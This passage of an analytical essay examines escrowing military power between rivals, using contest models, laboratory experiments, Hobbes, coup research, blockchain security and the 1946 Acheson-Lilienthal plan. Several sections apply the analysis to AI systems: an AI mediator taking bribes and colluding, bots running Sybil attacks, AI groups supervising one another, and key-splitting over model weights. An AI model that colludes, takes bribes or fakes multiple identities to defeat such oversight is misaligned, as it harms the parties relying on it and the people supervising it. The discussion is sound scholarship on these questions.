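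A party may exaggerate its strength to get better odds in the draw. Requiring it to deposit a share of what it claims helps expose this, because it cannot deposit tanks it does not have. But a deposit does not expose a party that understates its strength, which is the more dangerous lie with escrow because it leaves that party with forces nobody has counted.

An ally that adds 0.2 to the loser's side raises the loser's chance to 0.27, just as a reserve of that size does. The rivals can usually see potential allies and allow for them, but the draw may change an ally's mind. A neighbouring state with a capacity of 1 had little to fear while A and B were equal and watching each other. After the handover it borders one with a capacity of 1.6, and it may decide to help the loser while the loser survives. A deposit large enough to make the loser comply could therefore lead a third party that never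 agreed to the draw to intervene.

Rebuilding works more slowly. Because only proportions matter in Tullock's formula, the loser gains only if it grows faster than the winner. If the loser doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the winner grows by half, from 1.6 to 2.4, the loser's chance of winning reaches 0.25 and it would fight. That may not take long if the loser kept its engineers and has built the same things before.

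The winner can foresee this too, and may attack while the loser is still weak. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested this in a laboratory game with two stages. In each stage, a player whose power is rising offers a share of a sum of money to a player whose power is declining, who can accept or fight for all of it. If the declining player starts out strong enough, it can expect more from fighting at once than from being given all of the first stage's money, and the rising player cannot promise to be generous later. Such wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, when the players could talk beforehand, and when they played repeatedly with the same partner. These differences were much smaller than theory predicts, because some players fought when they had no reason to and others kept the peace when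 they stood to gain by fighting.

In an escrow, the winner of the draw is in the declining player's position, because its advantage is greatest on the day it receives the deposits. This also affects the loser's choice. Suppose the loser expects the winner to take something else worth 10 later if it complies. Complying would then cost the loser 10, so it would fight unless its chance of winning was 0.1 or less, and the required deposit would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. But a larger deposit leaves the loser weaker and the winner more able to take things, so the loser's fear may grow with the deposit.

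### Before the deposits arrive

At *s* = 0.6, the loser complies once the holder has delivered, because the winner then has 1.6. Before delivery, the winner has only 0.4, the same as the loser. An attack at that point has an even chance of success and is worth 50 − 20 = 30, so a loser that would comply after delivery would still attack before it.

This assumes that neither side can use deposits still in escrow during a fight. If the holder would release them as soon as the loser attacked, and the winner could use them immediately, the dangerous period would disappear. A bank can move money that quickly, but ships and soldiers take time to reach a new commander and learn to work under one. When half of the deposits have been delivered, the loser's chance of winning is still 0.4 / 1.4, or 0.29, and an attack is still worthwhile. Larger deposits shorten the dangerous period. If each side has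 deposited 0.8, the loser should comply once about three eighths of the total has arrived.

There is also some danger before the draw. Suppose A has deposited 0.6 and B has not yet deposited anything. B has 1 against A's 0.4, which gives it a 0.71 chance of winning if it attacks. Attacking is worth about 51 to B, while waiting for the draw is worth 50. The advantage is tiny, but it is a reason for the holder to take both deposits at the same time.

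Surprise makes an early attack more attractive. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, model war as a series of battles with negotiations in between. After each agreement, either side can attack using the resources the agreement just gave it. A side that attacks an unprepared opponent cannot collapse in that battle, but the opponent may. They argue that surprise usually decides a single battle and not a whole war, though one battle can be enough. Sparta ended the Peloponnesian War by destroying the Athenian fleet in a surprise attack at Aegospotami.

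In their explanation, deterrence fails because the victim of a surprise attack cannot believably threaten a long and ruinous war in reply, since both sides will want to settle quickly once the attack has happened. Similarly, in escrow, a loser that expects the winner to offer terms after one battle will put its cost of fighting well below the cost of a full war. If it puts the cost at 10 instead of 20, it will take a deposit of 0.8 to make it comply.

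### What the numbers leave out

The model assumes that everyone knows *m*, *c* and both capacities, but in practice the loser acts on its own estimates. If the rivals agree that *m* is 2 and deposit a third each, but the loser privately thinks *m* is 1, it will estimate its chance of winning at one in three and fight. Rivals who are unsure should set the deposit for the most optimistic loser they consider plausible. That deposit may be much larger than either is willing to make.

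Treating the cost *c* as fixed is another simplification. *The Costs of Conflict* criticises most earlier models of conflict for treating the destruction as unconnected to how heavily the two sides arm. Disarming the loser may likewise leave it with less to lose. Suppose it risks only the forces it still has, so that its cost is 20 if it deposited nothing and shrinks in proportion to what remains. At *m* = 1, its chance of winning shrinks at the same rate, so no partial deposit makes it comply. At *m* = 2, a deposit does work, but it has to be a half instead of a third.

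Some advantages can't be deposited. Yu (2025) extends Skaperdas's approach to contests in which a party may have a head start, which gives it some chance of winning even if it contributes nothing. Defenders who know the mountains they are fighting in might have such a head start. If a loser with no deposited or hidden forces left would still have a 0.25 chance of winning, no deposit can reduce that chance to 0.2.

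Of the factors the calculation omits, the value of future dealings favours escrow most. A loser that fights may forfeit trade, aid or the chance to win the next draw. If these are worth 10 to the loser, they add 10 to its cost of fighting, and the required deposit at *m* = 1 falls from 0.6 to 0.4. If they are worth 30, the loser will comply without any deposit.

### Losers of a coin toss in the laboratory

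The best evidence on future dealings comes from an experiment in which losers could ignore the result. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, put 198 students into fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, a pair disputed a prize of 100 francs, worth one dollar, that could not be split. The computer tossed a fair coin, and if both players agreed to the result, the winner got the prize. If either refused, both spent francs in a contest where each player's chance of winning equalled their share of the total spending (Tullock's formula with *m* = 1). Each could expect to gain 25 francs from the contest, so a loser who cared only about money should never have accepted the coin toss.

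The experiment had three versions. In one, every pair saw the toss. In another, both players had to ask for it, and in the third, each also had to pay 5 francs.

| | Toss imposed | Toss optional and free | Toss optional at 5 francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that used the toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |

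More than half of the losers accepted a result that nobody enforced. Losers who had paid for the toss were the most likely to accept its result, but few pairs were willing to pay, so the paid version had the most fighting overall. Kimbrough and colleagues think that payment acted as a signal, since people who did not mean to comply had little reason to spend 5 francs. They found little evidence that losers complied out of fear of retaliation.

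This is encouraging for neighbours who will have many small disputes, but it is much weaker evidence about disputes over who takes a throne. A loser who gave up one dollar could hope to win the next toss against the same partner a minute later, while someone who loses a country may not get another chance. The last round was the most like a single draw for everything, but the analysis leaves it out, partly because behaviour changed as the game was ending.

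The same research group tested a binding coin toss in a separate experiment, *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014). The 180 students played in pairs, and each franc the stronger player spent in the contest counted for either 1.5 or 4 times as much as the weaker player's. Some pairs could agree beforehand to toss a fair coin instead, and the computer enforced the result. The nearly equal pairs (1.5 times) used the coin 63% of the time, and the unequal pairs (4 times) used it 40% of the time. In theory, the nearly equal pairs should always have used it and the unequal pairs never, because a player four times as strong can expect 64 from the contest and only 50 from a fair coin.

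Even with enforcement, therefore, some players refused to take part when the coin was clearly the better deal for them. The problem in the unequal pairs was simpler, and a coin weighted toward the stronger player could have solved it. An escrow might deliver the stake perfectly and still fail because one side won't enter the draw.

### A loser who can destroy the prize

All the calculations so far concern a loser who wants to capture the stake. A loser with no real hope of that may still be able to ruin it. The holder can protect a stake in a vault, but a province or a power station stays where it is, often among the loser's own people. A handful of them may be enough to wreck it, so depositing tanks does little to prevent sabotage.

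Suppose the stake is a weapons factory, and B has lost the draw. Winning the factory would have been worth 100 to B, but 40 of that came from A not having it. B can still get that 40 by destroying the factory. If sabotage succeeds three times in four and B gives up 20 to attempt it, the attempt is worth 0.75 × 40 − 20 = 10 to B. B will therefore attempt it even if the deposit has made open war hopeless.

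If A values the factory the same way, it would lose 60 if the factory were destroyed, so the threat of sabotage gives it an expected loss of 45. A would gain by paying B anything up to 45 to leave the factory alone, and B would accept anything over 10. The winner of the draw still gets the whole factory but now has to share some of its value. B must not be paid until it can no longer do damage, and A must not be able to stop paying once B has complied. The payment solves one commitment problem but creates a smaller one about money, which is easier to put in escrow.

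If fear of the other side having the stake accounts for more than half of its value, both sides do better to destroy it than to draw for it. Suppose the factory is worth 100 to each side, and 60 of that is relief that the other side does not have it. Destroying it before the draw gives each side 60, while the draw gives each an average of 50.

People also destroy things out of anger, when they gain nothing by it. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) studied this with three games. In each, two players divided their points between producing income and fighting, and the winner of the fight could take as much of the loser's income as they liked. In the first game, with 76 participants, the loser could do nothing about it. In a "scorched earth" game, with 64 participants, the loser could destroy some or all of their income before the winner decided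 how much to take. In a "resistance" game, with 66 participants, the loser could destroy income after seeing the winner's decision.

When players met a new opponent each round, the results were as follows.

| | Loser powerless | Scorched earth | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of points spent on fighting | 63% | 57% | 46% |
| Average share of income that losers destroyed | none | 35% | 25% |
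| Share that winners chose to take | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Share of losers' income that winners actually got | 98% | 63% | 46% |
| Average earnings, as a share of starting points | 37% | 34% | 47% |

Losers who could destroy their income often did, and in the scorched earth game almost a third of them destroyed all of it. The prospect of destruction made winning less profitable, and in the resistance game players spent significantly less on fighting. Only that game left them significantly better off, because the winner knew that the loser would react to how much it took and so usually took less. In the scorched earth game, losers had to guess how much the winner would take, and they expected the worst and destroyed their income in advance.

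Lacomba and colleagues also had the same pairs play ten rounds together. Between 31% and 42% of pairs settled into lasting peace, with no significant difference between the games. Peace that followed a fight always began with one player spending nothing on fighting. Destroying income did not make such peace more likely, though the threat of it seems to have restrained winners.

In these games, a loser who expected the winner to take everything gave up nothing by destroying it first, and faced no punishment afterward. A real saboteur risks prison or retaliation, and may have to live in the ruined province. Even so, the contrast between the two games suggests that when an escrow covers anything the loser can still reach, the parties should fix the loser's compensation before the draw and let the loser see that the holder has it. The loser then doesn't have to guess what the winner will leave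 it.

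## Does the party that holds the power become its owner?

A deposit large enough to make the loser comply may also make the holder stronger than both depositors. Until the release, the holder has the forces that A and B gave up, and it may refuse to release them. This is the main objection to putting power in escrow, and it is much older than the bargaining theory of war.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes began with the problem that escrow is supposed to solve. When two people with no government over them make an agreement, whoever keeps their side first "does but betray himself to his enemy," because promises are too weak to restrain ambition and anger. Hobbes thought the only remedy was for everyone to "confer all their power and strength" on one man or assembly, the sovereign, who could then use it to punish anyone who broke an agreement.

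Hobbes openly accepted that the sovereign promises its subjects nothing. The subjects make their covenant with one another and not with the sovereign, so the sovereign cannot break its word. Hobbes considered a conditional grant of power useless, because if some subjects said that the sovereign had broken the conditions and the sovereign denied it, no judge could decide between them and they would return to fighting. An escrow of armed force is a conditional grant of this kind, since A and B give the holder their forces on condition that it delivers them to the winner.

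Hobbes did not think a time limit made it safer to lend power. He wrote, without giving a count, that republics had lost their power to temporary dictators and protectors more often than infant kings had lost theirs to regents. He also argued that if an assembly elects a king for a term and can choose the next one, the assembly, not the king, is sovereign all along. By the same reasoning, if A and B can each take their forces back at will, they have deposited nothing, and the loser will take its share back, but if they can't, the holder can keep everything.

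Hobbes had two replies to the complaint that subjects would be miserable under such a ruler: no ruler's abuses compare with the miseries of civil war, and rulers gain little by weakening the people whose vigour makes them strong. The first reply is partly right for escrow, since an unreliable holder can still be better than a fight. If A and B are evenly matched and fight over a stake worth 100, losing 20 each in the fighting, each can expect 30. A draw with a reliable holder is worth 50 to each, so both would prefer the draw as long as they thought the holder more than 60% likely to deliver. This calculation leaves out the forces that a depositor also loses if the holder cheats it. The second reply applies to a ruler who means to govern the depositors for years, but a holder who only wants the stake may not care how vigorous they are.

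### How strong the holder would be

Hobbes's subjects give up nearly everything, while A and B may need to deposit much less. The two-agent model that gave the size of their deposits also gives the holder's chance of keeping them, though again only as an illustration. Each rival starts with a capacity of 1 and deposits a share *s*, so the holder has 2*s* and the depositors together have 2(1 − *s*). If the holder has no forces of its own, its chance of beating both of them is

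*q* = *s*^*m* / [*s*^*m* + (1 − *s*)^*m*].

Suppose the holder values the stake at *V*, as the rivals do, and loses *c* by fighting for it. Seizing the deposits is then worth *qV* − *c* to the holder, so it will be honest only if honesty is worth at least as much.

With *V* at 100, *c* at 20 and *m* at 1, each side must deposit 0.6. The holder then has 1.2 against the depositors' 0.8, which gives it a 0.6 chance of winning and an expected gain of 40 from seizing. When *m* is 2, each side must deposit only a third, so the holder's chance falls to 0.2 and its expected gain to zero. The table gives the holder's expected gain for the same costs and exponents as before, if each side makes the smallest deposit that deters the loser.

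| Cost of fighting (*c*), with *V* = 100 | Holder's gain if *m* = 0.5 | Holder's gain if *m* = 1 | Holder's gain if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| 20 | 53 | 40 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | −23 |
| 40 | 4 | −20 | −39 |

In this model, the holder gains by seizing the deposits whenever the required deposit is more than a third, whatever the values of *V*, *c* and *m*. With deposits of exactly a third, the depositors together are twice as strong as the holder, and the winner would be twice as strong as the loser. The holder and the loser would therefore face the same odds, and if a third is the required deposit, those odds are just bad enough to deter both. With larger deposits, the holder has a better chance than the loser would have.

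The objection is therefore strong when the stake is worth much more than a fight would cost, or when the stronger side often loses, because either condition requires large deposits. Disputes over a throne or a whole country will usually meet at least one of these conditions. The objection is weak when fighting is ruinous and the stronger side almost always wins.

Even the favourable cases depend on the depositors fighting the holder together. When *m* is 2 and each has deposited a third, a holder that faces only one of them has a 0.5 chance of winning and can expect to gain 30. Each depositor may also hope that the other will do the fighting. If both fight, they have a 0.8 chance of winning, which makes a later draw worth 40 to each, or 20 after subtracting the 20 that each spends on the fight. If only one fights, the other spends nothing and has a 0.5 chance of a draw worth 50, which is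 worth 25. But this depends on the winning depositor, who would then have all the deposits, still agreeing to hold the draw, and doubt about that may be the best reason to join the fight.

After the draw, the loser has even less reason to help, since it gets nothing if the holder delivers. The holder could recruit the loser instead. Together they would have a 0.8 chance of beating the winner, so they could expect 80 from a fight that cost them 40 between them. Such a plot is harder to arrange because the loser would have to trust a holder that had just cheated someone else. The rivals can make it harder still by agreeing that the loser will receive some compensation once the winner has the deposits, so that the loser also wants the holder to deliver.

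Barzel (2009), in *Collective Action and Collective Decisions*, argues that people must organise collectively to protect themselves from their own protectors. For A and B, this would mean agreeing on a joint defence, with plans and a command structure, before either deposits anything. Two parties close to war with each other would find this hard to do.

The calculation also assumes that the holder has no power without the deposits. If the holder were a neighbouring state with a capacity of 1, it would have 1.67 against the depositors' 1.33 in the favourable case, and could expect to gain 41 instead of nothing. A weak holder is better in this respect, though rivals may prefer an impressive one.

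### Why a bank is easier to trust

The Bank of England could not have used the billions it held under the Algiers Accords to defeat the United States or Iran. It would have needed soldiers and weapons, and a bank that had just taken two governments' money would have struggled to buy them. Ordinary holders of money are even weaker. An escrow company that keeps a house buyer's deposit soon faces a court backed by the police, who are funded by the rest of the country with far more money than the deposit.

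A and B could in principle find an outsider to police the holder. When *m* is 1 and the holder has 1.2, an outsider with a capacity of 4 that promised to help the depositors would cut the holder's chance to 1.2 / 6, or 0.2, and the holder would have no reason to cheat. But an outsider with a capacity of only 3 could have deterred the loser without any deposits by promising to help the winner, because the loser would have had 1 against their combined 4. So escrow does little for rivals who already have a strong and trustworthy outsider, and rivals without one must find another check on the holder.

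### What it costs to do without an authority

*Trust at Scale* (Budish 2024) studies how expensive such a check can be. A blockchain such as Bitcoin's has no holder and no court to enforce it. If the computers that maintain the ledger disagree, the version with the most computing work behind it prevails. Anyone who can assemble a majority of the computing power can therefore rewrite recent entries, for example to spend the same coins twice.

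Budish argues that the ledger is secure only if an attack costs more than it would yield. Anyone can join the network and compete for the reward for adding a block of transactions, so people keep joining until their combined costs roughly equal the reward. To take over the ledger, an attacker needs more computing power than all of them combined for as long as the attack lasts. The system must therefore keep paying its honest participants sums that are large compared with what an attacker could gain.

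In recent years, Bitcoin's participants have earned about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. If an attacker had to match a full day of their computing work, the attack would cost about $36 million, and the ledger would be protected only against attacks that yielded less than that. To resist an attack worth a thousand times as much, the system would have to pay participants a thousand times as much every day. These figures may overstate the protection, because an attacker also earns the rewards for the blocks it adds. Budish shows that under ideal conditions for the attacker, these rewards cover the entire cost of the attack.

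Conventional security is much cheaper. A bank robber has to get past the guards and then police reinforcements, and still risks prison. The same police can protect many banks, and the threat of prison deters many would-be robbers, so the courts never have to try them. Budish compares this to a country that does not need to station its whole army at the border because it can summon reserves and retaliate against an invader.

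Budish estimates that an attack becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive if attackers lose their equipment or other capital as well as their running costs. But they lose that capital only if the currency collapses or someone punishes them. A collapse is itself a disaster, and it gives saboteurs a reason to attack. Some blockchains require participants to pledge coins that the software can confiscate. Budish reports that confiscation can punish an attacker without harming honest participants only if the network is very reliable and the attacker has less than two thirds of the pledged coins. The rough intuition is that a large enough attacker controls the process for imposing punishment.

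A holder with most of two rivals' forces is in much the same position, because any punishment would have to come from the forces it already has. But Budish's bound suggests one advantage of escrow. Securing a blockchain costs money for as long as it operates, whereas an escrow of power needs protection only from deposit to delivery, so a quick handover reduces the total protection it needs.

### Several holders who must agree

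The rivals could divide the deposits among several holders. Suppose that *m* is 1 and that three holders have 0.4 each. A holder that tries to seize the stake alone faces the other two and both depositors. Its chance of winning is 0.4 / 2, or 0.2, so it can expect to gain nothing. If all three conspire, they have the same 0.6 chance as a single holder, but their gain depends on how much they lose in the fight. If each loses 20, their combined losses cancel out the expected 60. If they can fight as one army and lose only 20 in total, they can expect to gain 40.

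In this example each holder has a small army that it can use without the others. Secret sharing works better in this respect, because one share of a cryptographic key is useless alone, and the same method could be extended to computing chips that run only when several parties give permission. The risks of theft and obstruction then depend on how many custodians must agree. If all three must, a thief has to corrupt all of them, but the loser can block delivery by bribing one. If any two are enough, the thief and the loser each have to corrupt two. With seven custodians, five of whom must agree, the thief has to corrupt five and the loser three.

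Hobbes thought that dividing power was a mistake. A ruler who gives up command of the army can't enforce the courts' judgments, and one who can't raise money can't make use of an army. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers. His objection is weaker against escrow, because a government has to act every day, while the custodians have only one delivery to make. But custodians could still take opposing sides, as people did in the civil war. If one favours A and another favours B, the draw may end with each returning part of the deposits to the party it favours.

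Bribery is also hard to detect. Sun and colleagues warn that a mediator among AI agents may take bribes to report false information about them, at little risk if no single agent can prove it. Collusion remains possible even if the agents take turns as mediator. Bots are also more prone than people to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, so three custodians could secretly have the same owner and offer no more protection than one.

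Increasing the number of depositors can help more than increasing the number of holders. *Trustworthy Computing* describes a group of AI programs, such as 20 with similar abilities, that jointly supervise one another. Some supervisors only grant or withhold access keys under fixed rules, which takes little ability. Others must be capable enough to match or overtake any single member when given extra resources from the group.

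The size of such a group affects whether its enforcer could defeat all the members together. By the two-agent numbers, with *m* at 1, an enforcer must be four times as strong as a member that breaks the rules. If 20 equal members each lend it a sixth of their capacity, it has 3.33 against the offender's remaining 0.83, which is enough. But it has only a one in six chance of defeating all 20 together, so it would lose by trying. Two rivals would each have to lend two thirds of their capacity to make an enforcer equally effective, and it would then have a two in three chance of defeating them both together. Hobbes's sovereign ruled a multitude, so it could in principle have been strong enough to restrain any one subject but too weak to defeat them all. Hobbes observed that the weakest man can kill the strongest by joining with others in the same danger.

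### A holder that can destroy but not use

The rivals could give the holder the ability to destroy their weapons instead of giving it weapons. Suppose that inspectors fit three quarters of each side's weapons with charges that only the holder can set off. If the loser attacks, the holder destroys those weapons, leaving the loser with 0.25 against the winner's 1. When *m* is 1, this gives the loser a 0.2 chance of winning, just low enough to deter it. The required share is larger than the 0.6 deposit because the winner doesn't receive the loser's weapons. The holder never has an army, and it doesn't have to destroy anything if the loser complies.

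For an AI model, the holder could keep one of the two parts of a key needed to decrypt the weights. It could make the encrypted weights unusable by deleting its part, but it could not run the model with that part alone. However, deleting the part would not affect any copies the developer made before encrypting the file. Similarly, the owner of a booby-trapped missile has engineers who may find a way to remove the charge.

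Such a holder can't conquer anyone, but it can still be corrupt. The loser might pay it to blow up the winner's weapons instead. The loser would then have 1 against the winner's 0.25 and could expect 80 from a fight that cost 20, so it would pay up to 60 for this. The winner has even more to lose and would probably outbid it. A corrupt holder could therefore make money from the winner just by listening to the loser's offers, and so take much of the power's value without owning the power.

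The holder can limit this danger by removing the charges from the winner's weapons immediately after the draw. The loser's charges have to stay until the loser can no longer gain by fighting, which may take years. During that time, anyone who steals the firing codes can disarm the loser. A neighbour who wants to invade the loser would have a reason to steal them, and so would anyone who wants the settlement to fail. Budish's blockchains have the same weakness, because they also rely on the threat of ruin and so attract people who would profit from the ruin.

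### A holder with its own reasons to be honest

Hobbes sensibly held that the guardian of an infant king should be whoever has the most interest in preserving the child's authority and the least to gain from the child's death. By the same rule, rivals should look for a holder that has almost no use for the stake, or that would lose something valuable by cheating.

A reputation can be valuable in this way. Budish contrasts blockchains with trust between parties who expect to keep dealing with each other, where a cheater loses all the future benefits. When *m* is 1 and *c* is 20, honesty has to be worth 40 to the holder. If the holder values each year's income at 95% of the previous year's, a yearly fee of 2, starting now and continuing indefinitely, is worth exactly 40. That is a modest 2% of the stake's value. But if the stake is worth 1,000 instead of 100, cheating is worth 940 and the fee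 has to be 47. The holder must also expect the business to continue. An escrow company can expect more house sales, but rivals for a country may need a holder only once.

Governments face a similar problem with their own armies, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow the ruler. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. Among dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, coups accounted for more than two thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader.

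McMahon and Slantchev nonetheless think the usual account of the dilemma is wrong, because a general who seizes power must then defend it against the state's other enemies. They model both the coup and the fight against an outside enemy with Tullock's formula at *m* = 1, adjusted for the general's competence. In the example here, a general of ordinary competence has an army four times as strong as the ruler's own defences, so a coup succeeds with probability 0.8. The general values being ruler at 1 and loyal service at 0.5, and attempting a coup reduces the general's payoff by 0.1. The results for a weak and a strong outside enemy are as follows.

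| | Enemy with strength 1 | Enemy with strength 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the army beats the enemy | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Value of loyalty to the general | 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
| Value of a coup to the general | 0.80 × 0.80 − 0.1 = 0.54 | 0.80 × 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.10 |

A strong enemy makes the general loyal because supreme power is worth less to someone who will probably lose it soon, while the losses from staging a coup stay the same. McMahon and Slantchev show that if the ruler knows how serious the threat is, some combination of rewards and restrictions will always keep the army loyal, though sometimes it makes the army less effective. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who overestimates the enemy gives the general a large army, and the general, who knows the enemy is weak, uses it for a coup.

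An escrow holder might stay honest because, if it kept the stake, other states would soon take it. But the depositors have to judge whether this is true, and the holder probably knows more about its own allies and enemies than they do. A danger that keeps the holder honest may also threaten the winner, who will have to defend the same stake.

A holder may also betray the winner by doing nothing. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. Similarly, a holder that will be safe whoever controls the stake may quietly delay delivery when it sees the loser preparing to attack. It would help to pay the holder only when the winner confirms full delivery, as long as the winner can't avoid the fee by refusing to confirm.

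Long acquaintance seems to make armed partners more trustworthy. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded in rebellion are usually very durable, and suggest that rebel leaders and their commanders can share power credibly because they have fought together for years. A holder who shared such a history with both rivals would be valuable but hard to find, since anyone who has fought beside one rival for years has probably fought against the other.

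### A successor that both rivals build

All these remedies are ways to control a holder that already has its own interests. AI systems might instead be able to build a holder that pursues only the goals they agreed on. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each hides from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must still manage employees whose interests differ from the company's. Dai suggested that two AI systems could merge without this last problem by building a third system to pursue a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their information and physical assets to it.

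The two systems would have to inspect the third only while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what program an existing system is running, since an existing system may have something to hide. If so, Dai thought, any society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that could not merge might instead modify themselves to share a common goal and have a trusted third party check the change. But Dai noticed that this process might stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain. Two rivals start in that position, so it matters whether they can build a holder that neither has to trust blindly.

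A weighted average works badly for an indivisible stake. If the successor gives A's wishes a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4, it will give A the stake every time, rather than six times in ten, because that always scores higher. To give B a 40% chance, the rivals would have to build a weighted draw into the successor's instructions, or hold the draw first and let the result determine the successor's goal.

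The rivals must also decide who transfers first. This is easier with a successor than with an ordinary holder, because they can program it to act entirely for A if B fails to transfer, and entirely for B if A fails to. It follows the joint plan only after both have transferred. A then loses little by going first, since its resources are still working for A's goals. Each side still has to verify that the other has transferred everything, including the loyalty of people and machines that used to take its orders. Some assets, such as a licence or an alliance, can't be transferred without a third party's consent.

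The proposal depends most heavily on inspection. *why should we expect ais to coordinate well* compares AI systems reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. It also doubts that AI systems will have explicit goals to average. Building a new system only partly avoids the problem of an existing one with something to hide. Developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing out their goals, so two rivals could watch every step of the training and still not know what the finished system would do with their armies. Dai's claim that inspection would be easier is more convincing for a program that its builders write and can fully understand.

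Even with perfect inspection, the rivals would still have to agree on what the successor should do. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni includes the contents of a jointly trained successor's model spec, the document that sets out how it should behave, among the things AI systems might bargain over. Each system could also have a successor of its own bargain on its behalf, and that successor might be committed never to accept less than half. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, they may never build anything together.

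Dai proposes a merger, not an escrow. An escrow holder releases the deposit when the agreed event happens, but Dai's successor keeps everything permanently. If the two original systems then shut down, it has no depositors left to cheat. Hobbes described the founding of a state in similar terms, as "more than consent, or concord" and a real unity of all the subjects in one person. He admitted that a ruler has private interests and usually puts them first when they conflict with the public's. If the inspectors are right about the successor, it could improve on Hobbes's sovereign by having no private interests.

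Royal families sometimes tried to merge rival claims to power through marriage, much as AI systems might merge by building a joint successor. In 1486 Henry VII, the heir to the Lancastrian claim to the English throne, married Elizabeth of York, and their children inherited both claims. Neither family could set the children's goals in advance, though, and parents usually hand over their power as late as they can. AI systems that planned to merge would hand it over as early as possible, because they would be building the successor to avoid a fight.

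The rivals could also build a temporary successor whose only purpose is to make the draw, deliver both deposits to the winner and shut down. This would be a true escrow. If the deposits are tokens, the holder can be a short program that both sides can read. But a holder that has to command soldiers or guard a stock of chips needs much broader abilities, which make it harder for the inspectors to be sure that it will give everything up at the end.

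## Have weapons ever been put in trust?

Nobody has yet built a holder whose goals both rivals can inspect. Governments and rebels have instead tried to put weapons, or the materials for making them, in the care of ordinary institutions. They wanted a way out of an arms race, fuel for a reactor or a safe election, and none of them drew lots. But they still had to decide what each side would deposit, who would look after it and when it would be returned.

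### An agency to own the dangerous plants

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Five consultants to the State Department, looking for an alternative to an arms race, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). The report proposed that all countries hand over the dangerous parts of atomic energy work to a new United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee the consultants advised, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

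The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It would also own the refineries, the plants that separate uranium for bombs, the reactors that produce plutonium, and the stockpiles, and it would do its own research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still run research reactors, make radioactive isotopes and eventually generate power. For these purposes the Authority would lease them "denatured" material, which it had mixed with other isotopes to make it unsuitable for bombs. (Denaturing protects uranium better than plutonium, since even plutonium from ordinary power reactors can be made to explode.)

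The consultants chose ownership because it makes cheating easier to see. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and an inspector who finds one doesn't have to work out what the uranium is for, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. The consultants did not believe inspection alone could enforce a ban on atomic weapons, but they thought a secret program running all the way from mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

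The Authority would have had most of the world's capacity to make atomic bombs, but no army. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it could not have defended a plant against the country where the plant stood, and a United Nations guard could have been "little more than a token." The consultants therefore wanted the Authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others could take over the ones on theirs. They estimated that the first government would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect a war. If the others responded within days, its head start would be small compared with that year.

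Suppose that five countries host equal shares of the plants, with the same illustrative numbers as before (a stake worth 100, a loss of 20 from fighting, and *m* at 1). A country that seizes its fifth has a 0.2 chance of beating the other four together, so its expected gain is zero. If only two countries host the plants, the one that moves first has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 30. The design therefore works better with more hosts, provided that all the others respond to a seizure. The consultants hoped that they would, because a seized plant would be a "clear, simple, and vivid" signal.

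Unlike an ordinary escrow, this arrangement had no release date and no winner, but it had an implicit rule for returning the deposits. If the Authority collapsed, each country would end up with whatever was on its own soil, so the locations of the plants determined in advance what each would get back. Those locations also protected the depositors from the Authority, because officials who wanted to keep the plants for themselves would have needed the host governments' consent.

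Countries with equal plants would still have been unequal, because in 1946 most of the people with tacit knowledge of weapons design worked for the United States. If every host had seized its plants in the same week, the Americans would probably have won the race to make bombs with them. The consultants expected this knowledge to become widespread, but only over several years.

### Who would give up what first

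The order of the deposits caused more trouble than the final design. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, which meant sending geologists into other countries, including the Soviet Union. The United States would keep its bombs, its production plants and the Los Alamos laboratory until dates that governments had yet to negotiate. It would release theoretical information early, but practical know-how only when the Authority needed it for a particular task. The consultants thought the theory might save a rival a year or so, or no time at all.

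They also told American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." This was a sensible reassurance to give Congress, but to the Soviet government it meant having to open its territory to foreign surveyors while its main rival still had a monopoly on the bomb.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch proposed a changed version that relied less on owning mines outright and more on controlling them. It said explicitly that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once an adequate system of control was working. The most disputed change concerned enforcement. The consultants had relied on early warning, but Baruch wanted punishment to be certain, and no permanent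 member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

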